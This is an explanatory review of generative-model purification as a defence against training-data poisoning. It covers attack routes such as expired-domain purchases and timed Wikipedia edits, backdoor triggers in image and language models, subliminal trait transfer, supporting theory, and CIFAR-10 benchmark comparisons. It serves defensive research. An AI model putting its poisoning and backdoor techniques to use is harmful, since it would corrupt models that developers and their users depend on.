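# Purifying Training Data with Generative Models as a Defence Against Data Poisoning

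## What data poisoning is and what purification is meant to do

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training items so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training code, because ordinary training fits the poisoned items along with all the others. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines the attack similarly and distinguishes it from jailbreaks, in which a user gets a finished model to break its safety rules.

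Concern about data poisoning has grown with foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Pretraining is the long first run on this broad data, much of it from the web, and fine-tuning is a shorter run on a narrower dataset. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage, and nobody can check every item in a web-scale dataset.

Purification is one proposed defence. Before training, the developer passes every item through a generative model, called the purifier, which returns a slightly changed version. An image purifier typically adds a little noise and then restores the picture. A text purifier is a language model that restates the passage, so purifying text is also called rewriting. These changes are meant to remove the poison while keeping the useful content.

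### How poison gets into the data

For years, researchers studied what an attacker could do with a poisoned dataset and mostly assumed that the attacker could poison one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways to do it.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domains. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a domain expires in the meantime, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million image-caption pairs. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released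 in August 2022, and an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images that day.

People still download from such lists. The team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. By a deliberately strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. An attacker also needs only a small share of the data. The team replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the set, and used it to train a model that matches pictures with text. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen picture.

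The other route requires an attacker to control the content for only minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots, which developers use as training text. The snapshot software works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article by adding the time it took to reach that article in the last snapshot to the start time of the new one. Carlini and colleagues' predictions were mostly accurate to within half an hour. The snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when the software reaches it, and although editors undo most vandalism quickly, roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves,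 and they say that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Both routes have direct fixes. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each original image (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all), and the downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. Six datasets adopted this after the team's warning. Checking hashes stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched, since websites resize and re-encode their pictures. Wikipedia could snapshot articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until trusted editors have reviewed it.

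Carlini and colleagues left open the general case of the web at large, where there is no trusted original to compare with and no editor to revert a bad page. A defence there has to work on the items themselves.

They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick, and found none. Open attempts at sabotage have appeared since. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that AI crawlers will collect it. When the report appeared in January 2026, it was unclear how many owners would join or whether developers could easily filter out the code.

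Fine-tuning data are easier to poison, because the sets are smaller and a single supplier may control a whole dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case, in which a laboratory fine-tunes its model on an instruction dataset (prompts paired with good answers) and an attacker has prepared the answers.

### Five carriers of poison

Researchers usually sort poisons by their effect on the model. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the work that argues most directly for purification, distinguishes three kinds. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Triggerless attacks make the model misjudge certain chosen inputs, and availability attacks make the data useless for training. Sorting poisons by carrier, the part of the item that holds the poison, is more useful for judging a purifier,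 because a purifier can change only the item.

**Faint pixel perturbations** are small changes spread over an image. The attacker keeps to a perturbation budget, the most that any pixel may change, often 8/255 or 16/255 of the full range. A change of 8/255 is about 3%, too little for a person to notice, while 16/255 is closer to being visible. The label is usually correct, which makes the item a clean-label poison. A well-known example is Nightshade, a tool from Chicago researchers that, according to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, imperceptibly alters pictures so that a model confuses a dog with a cat. A faint perturbation can also serve as a trigger. In the Narcissus attack, which Bhat and colleagues used heavily in their tests, the trigger stays within the budget, so it belongs in this category when poisons are sorted by carrier.

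**Visible or textual triggers**, such as a patch in the corner of a photograph or an odd word in a document, can be seen by anyone who looks at the poisoned item. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* summarises a study in which 250 training documents containing the word "sudo" were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever the word appeared. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), also lists whole sentences and writing styles as known triggers, though a style is much harder to identify than a word.

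**Wrong labels or captions** can leave the image and the text each looking harmless on its own, because the fault lies in the pairing. The expired-domain attack can work this way: the captions in the published list stay fixed, so the attacker finds one that suits the purpose and replaces the picture paired with it. Li and colleagues also describe backdoors that rely on a mismatch between picture and text, for instance in an object's colour.

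**Harmful or false content** hides nothing at all. The code that Poison Fountain hands out contains logic errors, and those errors are the poison.

**Statistical traces with no visible content** are the most recent carrier to attract serious study. They appear in subliminal learning, where one model passes a trait to another through generated data that do not visibly express it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), experimenters told a teacher model that its favourite colour was, for example, emerald, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers often became more likely to name that colour or a similar one, though it never received the instruction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extended the effect to eight new kinds of fine-tuning task, using animal preferences as the trait and filtering out references to the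 animal. Draganov and colleagues used the same effect to build an attack on ordinary instruction data, and paraphrasing every answer with another model did not reliably stop it.

A purifier will probably work much better on some of these carriers than on others. Restoring a picture to a natural look may well remove a faint perturbation, but a faithful restoration may keep a visible patch because it is part of what the picture shows. A purifier that changes only pixels leaves a wrong label in place. A rewrite is meant to preserve meaning, so false content will tend to survive it. Nobody can say which words would have to change to remove a statistical trace.

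### Purification beside other defences

Some surveys group purification and filtering together. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), for example, uses "sanitization" for identifying, removing or revising poisoned items. The difference matters here because removing an item requires deciding that it is suspect, a step that revising every item avoids.

| Defence | What it changes | What the defender needs |
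|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops suspect items and leaves the rest alone | A sign that separates poison from clean data, often also a guess at how much poison there is |
| Purification | Alters every item | A generative model suited to the kind of data; in principle, no knowledge of the attack |
| Robust training | Alters the training procedure | Control over the training run |
| Checks after training | Examine or repair the finished model, or screen its inputs | Access to the model, sometimes a small clean dataset, and some idea of what bad behaviour looks like |

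Filtering works only if it has a reliable sign that an item is poisoned. Many filters, as Bhat and colleagues describe them, train a model on the poisoned data, look for items that stand out in the model's internal features, drop them, and train again. These filters often assume that little of the data is poisoned, and they can fail when more of it is. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters image-text data, tries to avoid needing a known poison rate. It ranks the items by several features and uses the agreement among the rankings to decide which items to drop and how many.

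Filtering works no better than random deletion if the sign used to detect poison doesn't distinguish it from clean data. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B, a language model, on 10,000 items, 1% of them poisoned, and dropped the half with the highest loss (the items the model fitted worst). This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as dropping half the items at random would have. The poisoned items taught the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers suspect that their loss didn't stand out because the model had already learned how to refuse.

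Purification avoids this difficulty by treating all items alike, but it also changes the clean items, which are the great majority and don't need changing. One variant of PureGen combines the two methods by scoring the images first and purifying only those that look least natural.

Robust training includes adding noise, heavily varying the training images, training several models and pooling their answers, and limiting how much any single item influences the model. Bhat and colleagues object that such techniques often reduce accuracy and can require a lot of computing. They see an advantage in purification because it leaves the training code unchanged, so a developer can adopt a new training method without rebuilding the defence.

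Checks after training come last, and failures at this stage are the most expensive because the developer has already paid for the training run. Unlike defences applied to the data, however, these checks examine the model's behaviour directly, regardless of how the poison got in. Draganov and colleagues recommend them as a supplement to data-level defences, although their own audits caught the attack only some of the time and did worse with backdoors. For data written by another model, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

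### From cleaning inputs to cleaning training data

Purification began as a defence against a different problem, adversarial examples. These are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered slightly so that an already trained classifier gets them wrong. In adversarial purification, the defender runs each incoming image through a generative model before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, trace the method to two systems from 2018, Defense-GAN and one built on a model that generates images piece by piece. Later purifiers used energy-based models, which give natural inputs low scores and unnatural inputs high ones, so a purifier can nudge an image towards a lower score.

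Purification was attractive because the defender trains the purifier separately from the classifier and without reference to any attack. In principle, it can then handle attacks that nobody has seen yet, and the classifier needs no retraining. But purifiers generally performed worse than adversarial training, the standard alternative, in which the developer trains the classifier on attacked images. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, and reported better results than both earlier purifiers and adversarial training on the benchmarks of 2022.

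Running the purifier over a training set was a small extension. Some researchers did this to defend against availability attacks. Bhat and colleagues, a group mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles, instead targeted backdoors and targeted errors in work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They believed they were the first to use generative models against backdoors planted in training.

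Their argument for the method concerns much larger systems than the ones they tested. They write that as the use of foundation models grows, the field relies more on large datasets from diverse sources, often without the means to check them rigorously for imperceptible perturbations. For this reason, they recommend purifying datasets before training as a precaution. They call the method universal because it requires no information about the attack or the classifier.

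Bhat and colleagues ran narrower experiments, training small image classifiers such as ResNet-18 on benchmark sets of small pictures such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The poisons were faint perturbations within the budgets given above. The experiments did not include foundation models, text or web-scale datasets. The argument refers only to imperceptible perturbations, one of the five carriers, so "universal" is best read as covering different attacks that share that carrier. Separate experiments would be needed to show whether the proposal holds for captions, false content or statistical traces, or for language models.

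Mistakes can also do more harm when purifying training data than when purifying inputs to a trained model. A purifier that blurs away a detail in one input may spoil one prediction, but if it blurs that detail in every training item, the model may never learn it.

### Three separate questions

The usual measure of whether purification has removed the poison is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Availability attacks aim to make the model useless, so the measure for them is whether accuracy recovers.

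A purifier must also keep the useful content, which has to be assessed separately because a purifier that turned every image grey would remove every perturbation. For image classifiers, researchers report clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary, unattacked test items. Nie and colleagues describe the trade-off between removing perturbations and keeping content in terms of noise: too little leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the features a classifier uses to recognise the picture. Clean accuracy leaves out much of what matters for a foundation model, which people use for far more than sorting pictures into ten classes. For example, a rewritten page could keep its topic but lose a date or a line of working code.

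Purification can add substantially to training time. On CIFAR-10, Bhat and colleagues needed 923 seconds to purify the dataset with an energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with a diffusion model, on the same hardware that took 3,690 seconds to train one classifier. Purification thus added a quarter to the time for a single run with the energy-based model and more than doubled it with the diffusion model, not counting the time to train the purifier. They argue that one purified dataset can serve many training runs, which reduces the added time per run. That is reasonable for a benchmark that hundreds of people reuse, but it doesn't help a developer who purifies a web-scale corpus for one pretraining run.

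## How purifiers work and what theory says they can erase

Bhat and colleagues built both main kinds of image purifier into PureGen, one using an energy-based model and the other a diffusion model. Both involve randomness, so the same image comes out slightly different each time.

### Moving down the energy gradient

The score that an energy-based model gives an image x is called its energy, G(x), and a neural network computes it. The energy defines how probable the model makes each image:

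p(x) = exp(−G(x)) · q(x) / Z

Here q is a simple fixed distribution, and Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Low energy means high probability. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is an integral over every possible image, but a purifier needs only the slope of G, which does not depend on Z.

The developer trains the model without labels, repeatedly taking a batch of real images and a batch generated by the current model. Each update lowers the energy of the real images and raises that of the generated ones, until the two batches' effects on the network's weights cancel out. Bhat and colleagues ran 150,000 such updates.

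The purifier then applies the Langevin update, named after a physicist's description of particles jostled by heat:

x_new = x − s·∇G(x) + √(2s)·ε

The step size s is small. The gradient ∇G(x) gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the image slightly more natural. The last term adds fresh Gaussian noise ε, drawn separately for each colour value. Without this noise, the update would be ordinary gradient descent. Bhat and colleagues repeat the update 150 times before training a classifier from scratch, and up to 1,000 times in other settings.

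Their argument that this removes poison depends on the length of the chain of updates. If the chain runs forever, its output is a random draw from p(x), whatever image it started from. This erases all of the poison but also the original picture, so an image labelled "horse" may come back as a truck. A very short chain leaves most of the poison in place.

Between these extremes, Bhat and colleagues rely on metastability. The energy landscape has many basins, and a chain usually stays in one for a long time before crossing into another. In their example, an attacker perturbs an image of a horse so that a classifier labels it a dog. The perturbation is too small to move the image out of the region of horses, so a chain of medium length replaces the dog-like details with details typical of horses. The resulting image still shows a horse, though not exactly the one in the original photograph.

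The theory of Markov chains, random processes in which each step depends only on the current state, supports only half of this argument. It proves that the starting point of a suitable chain eventually stops affecting the result, but not that poison disappears before the class does. That depends on the landscape the network has learned, and Bhat and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which carelessly tuned models produced realistic images after short chains but unrealistic ones after long chains.

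For the medium chain, they measured how far a purified image was from its clean original and from the poisoned input. After about 150 Langevin steps, the output was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned input, and they used this crossing point to choose the length of the chain. This is a sensible way to pick a setting, but distance is a crude measure of removal, because an image can be closer to its original overall and still contain a faint remnant of the attacker's pattern. The crossing point also depends on the size of the perturbation, which a developer facing an unknown attack has to guess.

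### Adding noise part of the way

A diffusion model works with a fixed schedule of noise steps, usually 1,000. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

x_t = √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε

The number β_t sets how much noise step t adds. Because Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, nobody has to run the steps one at a time. The noised image at step t is

x_t = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε

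where a is the product of all the factors (1−β) up to that step. It is the share of the signal's variance that remains. It starts close to 1 and is almost 0 at step 1,000.

In training, the network receives a noised image together with the step number and has to predict the noise in it. To denoise, the purifier uses this prediction ε̂ to work backwards:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t·ε̂/√(1−a)) / √(1−β_t) + a little fresh noise

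It repeats this until step 0, adding fresh noise every time except the last. Generating a new picture starts from pure noise at step 1,000, whereas a purifier starts from the real image with only some noise added, so that the broad shapes survive and the denoiser fills in the fine detail. Bhat and colleagues typically add noise up to step 75, and at most to about step 125.

Most of a standard diffusion model's training covers heavier noise than purification applies, so a purifier never uses much of what the model learns. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on only the first 250 steps, after which about half of the signal's variance remains. A model trained this way cannot generate realistic images from pure noise, but all of its capacity goes to restoring lightly damaged ones.

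The measured benefit is modest. Against a strong version of the Narcissus attack, with 75 purification steps, the shorter training lowered average attack success from 9.1% to 7.1%, with a standard deviation of almost 7 points in both cases. Clean accuracy rose by about one point at 75 steps and nearly three points at 150, and this gain is more convincing because the spread is far smaller.

The energy-based model has learned which images are probable, and its chain stays close to the original image for longer than the diffusion model's output does. The diffusion model has to reconstruct the image from what remains after noise is added, so its output drifts further from the original as the number of steps grows. Bhat and colleagues found that the energy-based model preserved accuracy better, while the diffusion model was better suited to larger perturbations.

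### What the noise alone can erase

A short calculation shows that, at useful settings, the noise added by a diffusion purifier cannot fully explain how it removes poison, so the denoiser must do more than clean up that noise.

Take a clean image x and its poisoned copy x + δ, where δ is the attacker's perturbation, and noise both to the same step. Each becomes a Gaussian cloud of possible images with variance 1−a in every colour value. The centres of the two clouds are √a·x and √a·(x+δ), so they lie √a·|δ| apart, where |δ| is the length of the perturbation as a vector. The standard measure of how well one can tell two distributions apart is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two Gaussians with equal spread it is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance:

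D = a·|δ|² / (2(1−a))

The divergence is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A divergence of 0 means no test could distinguish the clean image from the poisoned one.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that nothing done after the noise is added can increase D, including denoising the data and training a model on the result. If the noise brought D close to zero, the poison would be gone whatever the denoiser and whatever pattern the attacker had chosen.

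A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. In a typical case, the attacker moves every value by 8/255. Diffusion models usually scale pixels to run from −1 to 1, which doubles the shift to 16/255, or about 0.063. Summing the square of this shift over all the values gives |δ|² ≈ 12.1. In the standard linear schedule, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps.

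| Noise step | Signal variance kept | Divergence | Error rate of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 94% | 93 nats | about 4 in a trillion |
| 125 | 85% | 33 nats | about 2 in 100,000 |
| 250 | 52% | 6.7 nats | about 3% |
| 638 | 1.6% | 0.1 nats | about 41% |

The last column gives the error rate of an observer who has both the clean image and the poisoned one and must decide which of them a noised picture came from. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, but at step 75 the observer is almost never wrong.

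At step 75, the shift in each colour value is only a quarter as large as the noise, so a single value gives little evidence of the perturbation. But the noise is independent from one value to the next and the perturbation is a fixed pattern, so an observer who knows the pattern can combine the evidence from all 3,072 values. The noise largely averages out, and the two clouds are almost 14 standard deviations apart.

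Reducing the divergence to 0.1 nats takes about 640 steps. At that point 1.6% of the signal's variance is left, and the denoiser would generate most of the picture rather than recover it. With a budget of 16/255, every divergence in the table is four times as large.

Poison is harder to erase from a whole dataset than from a single image, because the divergences add up when each image receives its own independent noise. If an attacker alters 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, a total divergence of about 0.12 nats remains even after the full 1,000 steps, which turn every image into nearly pure noise.

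Purification may still remove the poison. The divergence is only an upper bound on what can get through, and a denoiser may let through far less. A real training run is also a much weaker detector than an observer who has the clean original. But if a purifier works at step 75, this is mainly because the denoiser has learned what natural images look like and replaces the attacker's detail with more ordinary detail. That can be very effective against patterns that look unnatural, although it gives no guarantee against a pattern that the denoiser restores along with the rest of the image.

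The Langevin purifier has no equally simple formula, because the gradient moves the image between additions of noise. It depends in the same way on a learned model of natural images to remove poison.

### A theorem that gives no amount

In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly more hopeful conclusion. They studied availability attacks with small perturbations and state that sufficient random noise will largely assimilate any such poison. Their theorem shows that when the distributions of poisoned and clean images undergo the same noising, the divergence between them never rises as the noise increases.

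In the proof, the divergence falls at a rate equal to half the squared noise strength times the Fisher divergence, which measures how differently the two probability densities slope. The Fisher divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same, so more noise always brings poisoned and clean data closer together.

This is correct and consistent with the table above, where the divergence also falls at every step. But the theorem gives neither a rate that a developer could use nor an amount of noise that would be enough. "Sufficient" could mean step 100, which Wang and colleagues use in their own system, or a step at which the images are useless. The single-image calculation suggests the latter if the noise alone has to do the erasing.

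When Wang and colleagues gradually added noise to eight kinds of poison, fine-grained patterns soon looked like the noise, while smooth patterns, such as broad patches of tint, remained recognisable for longer. Their theorem does not capture this difference. The formula for D contains only the size of the perturbation, so an ideal observer would find a smooth pattern and a speckled one of equal size equally easy to detect. The difference must come from the imperfect detectors that matter in practice. People and neural networks both do something like averaging neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but keeps a smooth tint. A tint also resembles ordinary image content, so a denoiser is less likely to remove it.

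They therefore don't rely on diffusion alone. Adding enough noise to erase the smooth patterns would damage images that contain the fine-grained ones, so they add a moderate amount, denoise, turn some of the images grey at random and finish with a little more noise. Turning an image grey removes tints because it discards colour, and they found that smooth poisons mostly act through colour. They chose this patch for a known weakness by looking at existing attacks, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

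### A certificate for very small changes

A guarantee becomes possible if the defender allows some of the poison's influence to remain, provided that it cannot change the model's answer. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) worked out such a guarantee in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* and revised the paper in June 2025 under the title *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. The figures that follow are from the March 2024 version.

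Hong and colleagues adapt randomised smoothing, an established way of certifying a trained classifier against altered inputs. In the original method, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Their version instead adds noise of strength σ to every training image, denoises each image in a single pass, trains a classifier on the results, and repeats the process with fresh noise. The final prediction for a test image is the majority vote of all these classifiers. They suggest training more than 1,000.

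If the leading class wins at least a share p of the vote, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. (In practice the defender estimates p from a limited number of votes and uses a cautious lower bound.) No perturbation of the training set smaller than R can change the outcome of the vote. The reasoning is close to that of the divergence calculation. A small shift in the data can only slightly change how probable any outcome is after large random noise, and nothing done after the noising can enlarge the change. The proof needs no assumption about the denoiser. A good denoiser helps because classifiers trained on restored images agree more often than classifiers trained on noisy ones, which raises p.

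The certificate is limited in three ways. It applies to the models' vote, not to any single model. It covers attacks that aim to have a particular, unaltered test image misclassified, but not backdoors, in which the attacker also adds a trigger at test time. And it certifies only that the answer stays the same, which is of little use if the answer was already wrong.

The most severe restriction is the radius R, which limits the attacker's changes to the dataset as a whole. Hong and colleagues measure these changes as the sum of the perturbations of all the images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, moving every colour value of one CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74. With σ = 1.0, the strongest noise in their main tests, and 99% of the vote, R is about 2.3, which would cover at most one such image. The attackers in their experiments altered 500 images, with twice the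 change per pixel.

Accuracy falls quickly as the noise grows. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 models that Hong and colleagues trained for the certificate had clean accuracies between 92% and 58%, depending on σ. In separate tests, they trained classifiers from scratch on denoised data, and accuracy fell from 92% without the defence to 87% at σ = 0.1, 72% at σ = 0.25 and 41% at σ = 1.0. A pretrained model that they fine-tuned on denoised data lost much less accuracy and still reached 87% at σ = 1.0.

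This is encouraging for fine-tuning, and Hong and colleagues proposed two ways to use the effect. A defender can start from a model pretrained on another dataset, which recovered 6.5 to 13.2 points in many of their tests. The defender can instead train for a few epochs (passes through the data) on the original, possibly poisoned images, then switch to the denoised ones. This recovered 0.5 to 2.2 points.

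They claim that the guarantee still holds for both methods. This looks doubtful for the second, because the proof requires the poison to reach the model only through the noise, and a model first trained on the raw images has already been exposed to the poison directly. Starting from an outside model avoids the problem as long as the attacker had no access to that model's training data.

Hong and colleagues point to a very large gap between what they could certify and what attackers achieved. In work on altered inputs, the two are usually close. If a defender can certify 50% accuracy, a practical attacker may push it down to 55%. With poisoned training data, existing attacks failed even at perturbation sizes for which no certificate was available, often against a single model trained on denoised data. They offer two explanations. Today's attacks may be far from the strongest possible within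 their budget, or the mathematics may be too pessimistic. The first would mean that benchmark results overstate how well the defence works. Theory does not show which explanation is right, and only attacks designed against a purifier can test the first.

The certificate is also impractical for a foundation model, because a developer who pretrains a large model once cannot repeat the run a thousand times to collect votes. The CIFAR-10 models took only 15 seconds each to train, so training 10,000 of them took 1.7 days on one graphics processor.

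### Poison that belongs to the meaning

All of these results concern small changes to pixel values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does less well against availability attacks that alter an image with a convolution (a filter that blends neighbouring pixels) and don't cap the size of the change. They attribute this to diffusion purification in general, which they say can remove only perturbations of limited size.

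A visible trigger easily exceeds such limits. If an attacker places a white square of 5 × 5 pixels on a black part of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula above gives a divergence of about 2,300 nats at step 75, about 25 times that of the faint perturbation that changes every pixel. A denoiser crude enough to remove the square might also remove small objects that the developer wants to keep.

An image purifier leaves wrong labels in place because it changes only the images. Improving the purifier doesn't help, since preserving what a picture shows also preserves its mismatch with the label. A defence against wrong labels has to act on the labels. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes one that randomly flips training labels, trains many classifiers and certifies their combined prediction against an attacker who flips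 labels. The method is the same as for the image certificate, except that the noise is applied to the labels, which are what this attacker controls. For captioned images, a developer could have a model write new captions from the pictures, but the safety of the data would then depend on the captioning model.

The limit is most severe for text. If a poisoned page states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a faithful rewrite repeats the error in other words, and a model can learn it from either version. The data-processing inequality would protect the model if the true and false sentences led to nearly the same rewrites, but a rewriter that treated them alike would lose the difference in meaning it was supposed to preserve. The rewriter could fact-check the page instead, but this works only where it has the right answer, and elsewhere it may replace true statements with false ones.

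By the same reasoning, a paraphrase may well drop an odd word inserted into a sentence as a trigger, because the word adds nothing to the meaning. A paraphrase should be expected to keep a trigger that consists of a topic or a certain kind of request, because that is part of what the text is about. For example, poisoned examples that teach a model to refuse every question on some subject would still teach this after a careful paraphrase of both the questions and the refusals.

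The argument does not cover statistical traces of the kind found in subliminal learning. These traces are not part of the meaning a reader would take from the text, so a faithful rewrite need not preserve them. But a rewriter does not add a measured amount of noise to a sentence, as a diffusion model does to an image, so there is no comparable formula for how much of a trace could survive. Experiments are needed to find out whether rewriting removes them.

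## Benchmark tests against hidden perturbations in images

Most experimental evidence for purifying training data comes from small images with faint perturbations, and the main example is PureGen. Bhat and colleagues purified only the training images, so any fall in attack success had to come from what the classifier learned.

The main dataset was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images. CINIC-10 has the same classes and image size but mixes CIFAR-10 pictures with shrunken photographs from the ImageNet collection. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 tests, the purifiers learned from the 70,000 ImageNet photographs in CINIC-10.

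### Three attacks with correct labels

**Gradient Matching** is an attack meant to make a model misclassify one chosen test image. The attacker perturbs training images of another class so that they change the model's weights in a similar way to training on the chosen image with the wrong label.

**Bullseye Polytope** also has a single target and mostly threatens fine-tuning. The attacker perturbs training images so that their internal features in a network surround the target's. A classifier that learns the label of these images then tends to give the target the same label.

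**Narcissus** is a backdoor attack. The attacker computes a faint pattern that a network treats as highly typical of one class, then adds it to training images of that class. After training, adding the same pattern to any other image should make the model assign that image to the class.

For Gradient Matching, Bhat and colleagues used 100 published datasets, each with 500 altered images and one target, and counted how many targets the classifier misclassified as the attacker intended. For Narcissus, they made ten triggers, one per class, and measured the share of test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to each trigger's class when the trigger was added. They report the average across classes and the result for the worst class. The worst-class result is more useful to a defender because an attacker can choose the class that works best.

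They also left out the multiplier that strengthens the Narcissus trigger at test time, so an attacker who used it might do better than the figures below, with or without a defence. They chose attacks that were available or easy to generate, so they have no Narcissus result for Tiny ImageNet and no Gradient Matching result for CINIC-10.

### Purifiers and JPEG compression on CIFAR-10

In the basic Narcissus test, the attacker alters 500 images, or 1% of the dataset, by at most 8/255. Bhat and colleagues compared their purifiers with two earlier defences, EPIC and FRIENDS, and with ordinary JPEG compression. EPIC drops images whose effect on training looks isolated, and FRIENDS adds specially computed noise to each image. JPEG, which involves no machine learning, splits a picture into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block only roughly.

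| Defence | Average attack success | Worst class | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 93.59% | 94.89% |
| EPIC | 27.31% | 84.71% | 82.20% |
| FRIENDS | 8.32% | 71.76% | 91.01% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 5.76% | 43.36% | 93.43% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 1.78% | 4.13% | 92.94% |
| Diffusion purifier | 1.64% | 2.83% | 90.99% |
| Energy-based purifier | 1.39% | 2.50% | 92.92% |

Both purifiers bring attack success close to its lowest possible value. A classifier with 92.9% accuracy mislabels 7.1% of pictures, and if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 0.8% of pictures to the attacker's class even without a trigger.

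But JPEG compression at quality 75 gets almost the same result as the energy-based purifier. Their clean accuracy matches, and the 0.4-point gap in attack success is smaller than the variation between classes. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer a generative model. At this strength, Narcissus seems to fail whenever any process disturbs the images' fine detail enough.

Results are similar for Gradient Matching. The attack succeeds on 44 of the 100 targets without a defence, on none after diffusion purification (90.9% clean accuracy), and on one after energy-based purification (93.0%). The main comparison includes JPEG compression only at quality 25, which gives 0% attack success and 90.0% accuracy. The fuller results also include quality 50, which gives 0% success and 91.7% accuracy, higher than with the diffusion purifier.

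If an attack succeeds 0 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. For 0 out of 50, the usual number of Bullseye Polytope targets, it could be as high as about 6%. Bhat and colleagues repeated one Gradient Matching test and one Bullseye Polytope test with three random seeds. The average success rate stayed at or below 1% for each of the purifiers and for JPEG.

The results depend somewhat on the classifier. On MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, the energy-based purifier kept 91.8% accuracy against Narcissus, while JPEG compression at quality 75 kept 87.9%, with similar attack success. On the larger DenseNet121, their accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but attack success in the worst class was higher with JPEG (8.9%) than with the purifier (2.6%).

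*PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same group, examines the energy-based purifier in more detail. It tests different Langevin chain lengths on a classifier that trains in only ten epochs. The undefended classifier had already learned the Narcissus trigger by the end of the first epoch, so poison doesn't always need many passes through the data.

| Langevin steps | Average attack success | Worst class | Clean accuracy |
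|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 76.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| 25 | 10.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 91.5% |
| 300 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 90.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes within the first 50 steps. After that, attack success barely changes and accuracy slowly falls. Bhat and colleagues used distance measurements to set the chain length at about 150 steps, which was longer than this classifier needed and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The result at 25 steps is more worrying because at least one class remains almost completely vulnerable, even though the average attack success of 10.6% looks tolerable.

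The PureGen tests also include one availability attack, which alters every CIFAR-10 training image and reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy to 11.5%, barely better than guessing. Bhat and colleagues restored accuracy to 85.2% with the energy-based purifier, 83.5% with the diffusion purifier and 79.2% with JPEG compression. Converting the images to greyscale gives 81.3%, and AVATAR, an earlier diffusion purifier built for such attacks, gives 86.2%. They took both figures from AVATAR's own evaluation.

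### Fine-tuning on a small poisoned set

The purifiers have a clearer advantage in fine-tuning. Bhat and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on 500 images, 50 of which contained the Narcissus pattern. The attack's worst-class success rate was 98.3% without a defence, 3.4% with diffusion purification and 3.9% with the energy-based purifier. JPEG compression reduced it to 12.6% at quality 25, but only to 86.4% at quality 75, the setting that had worked well for training from scratch. The classifier was also less accurate with JPEG at quality 25 (87.6%) than with diffusion (90.7%) or the energy-based model (89.8%).

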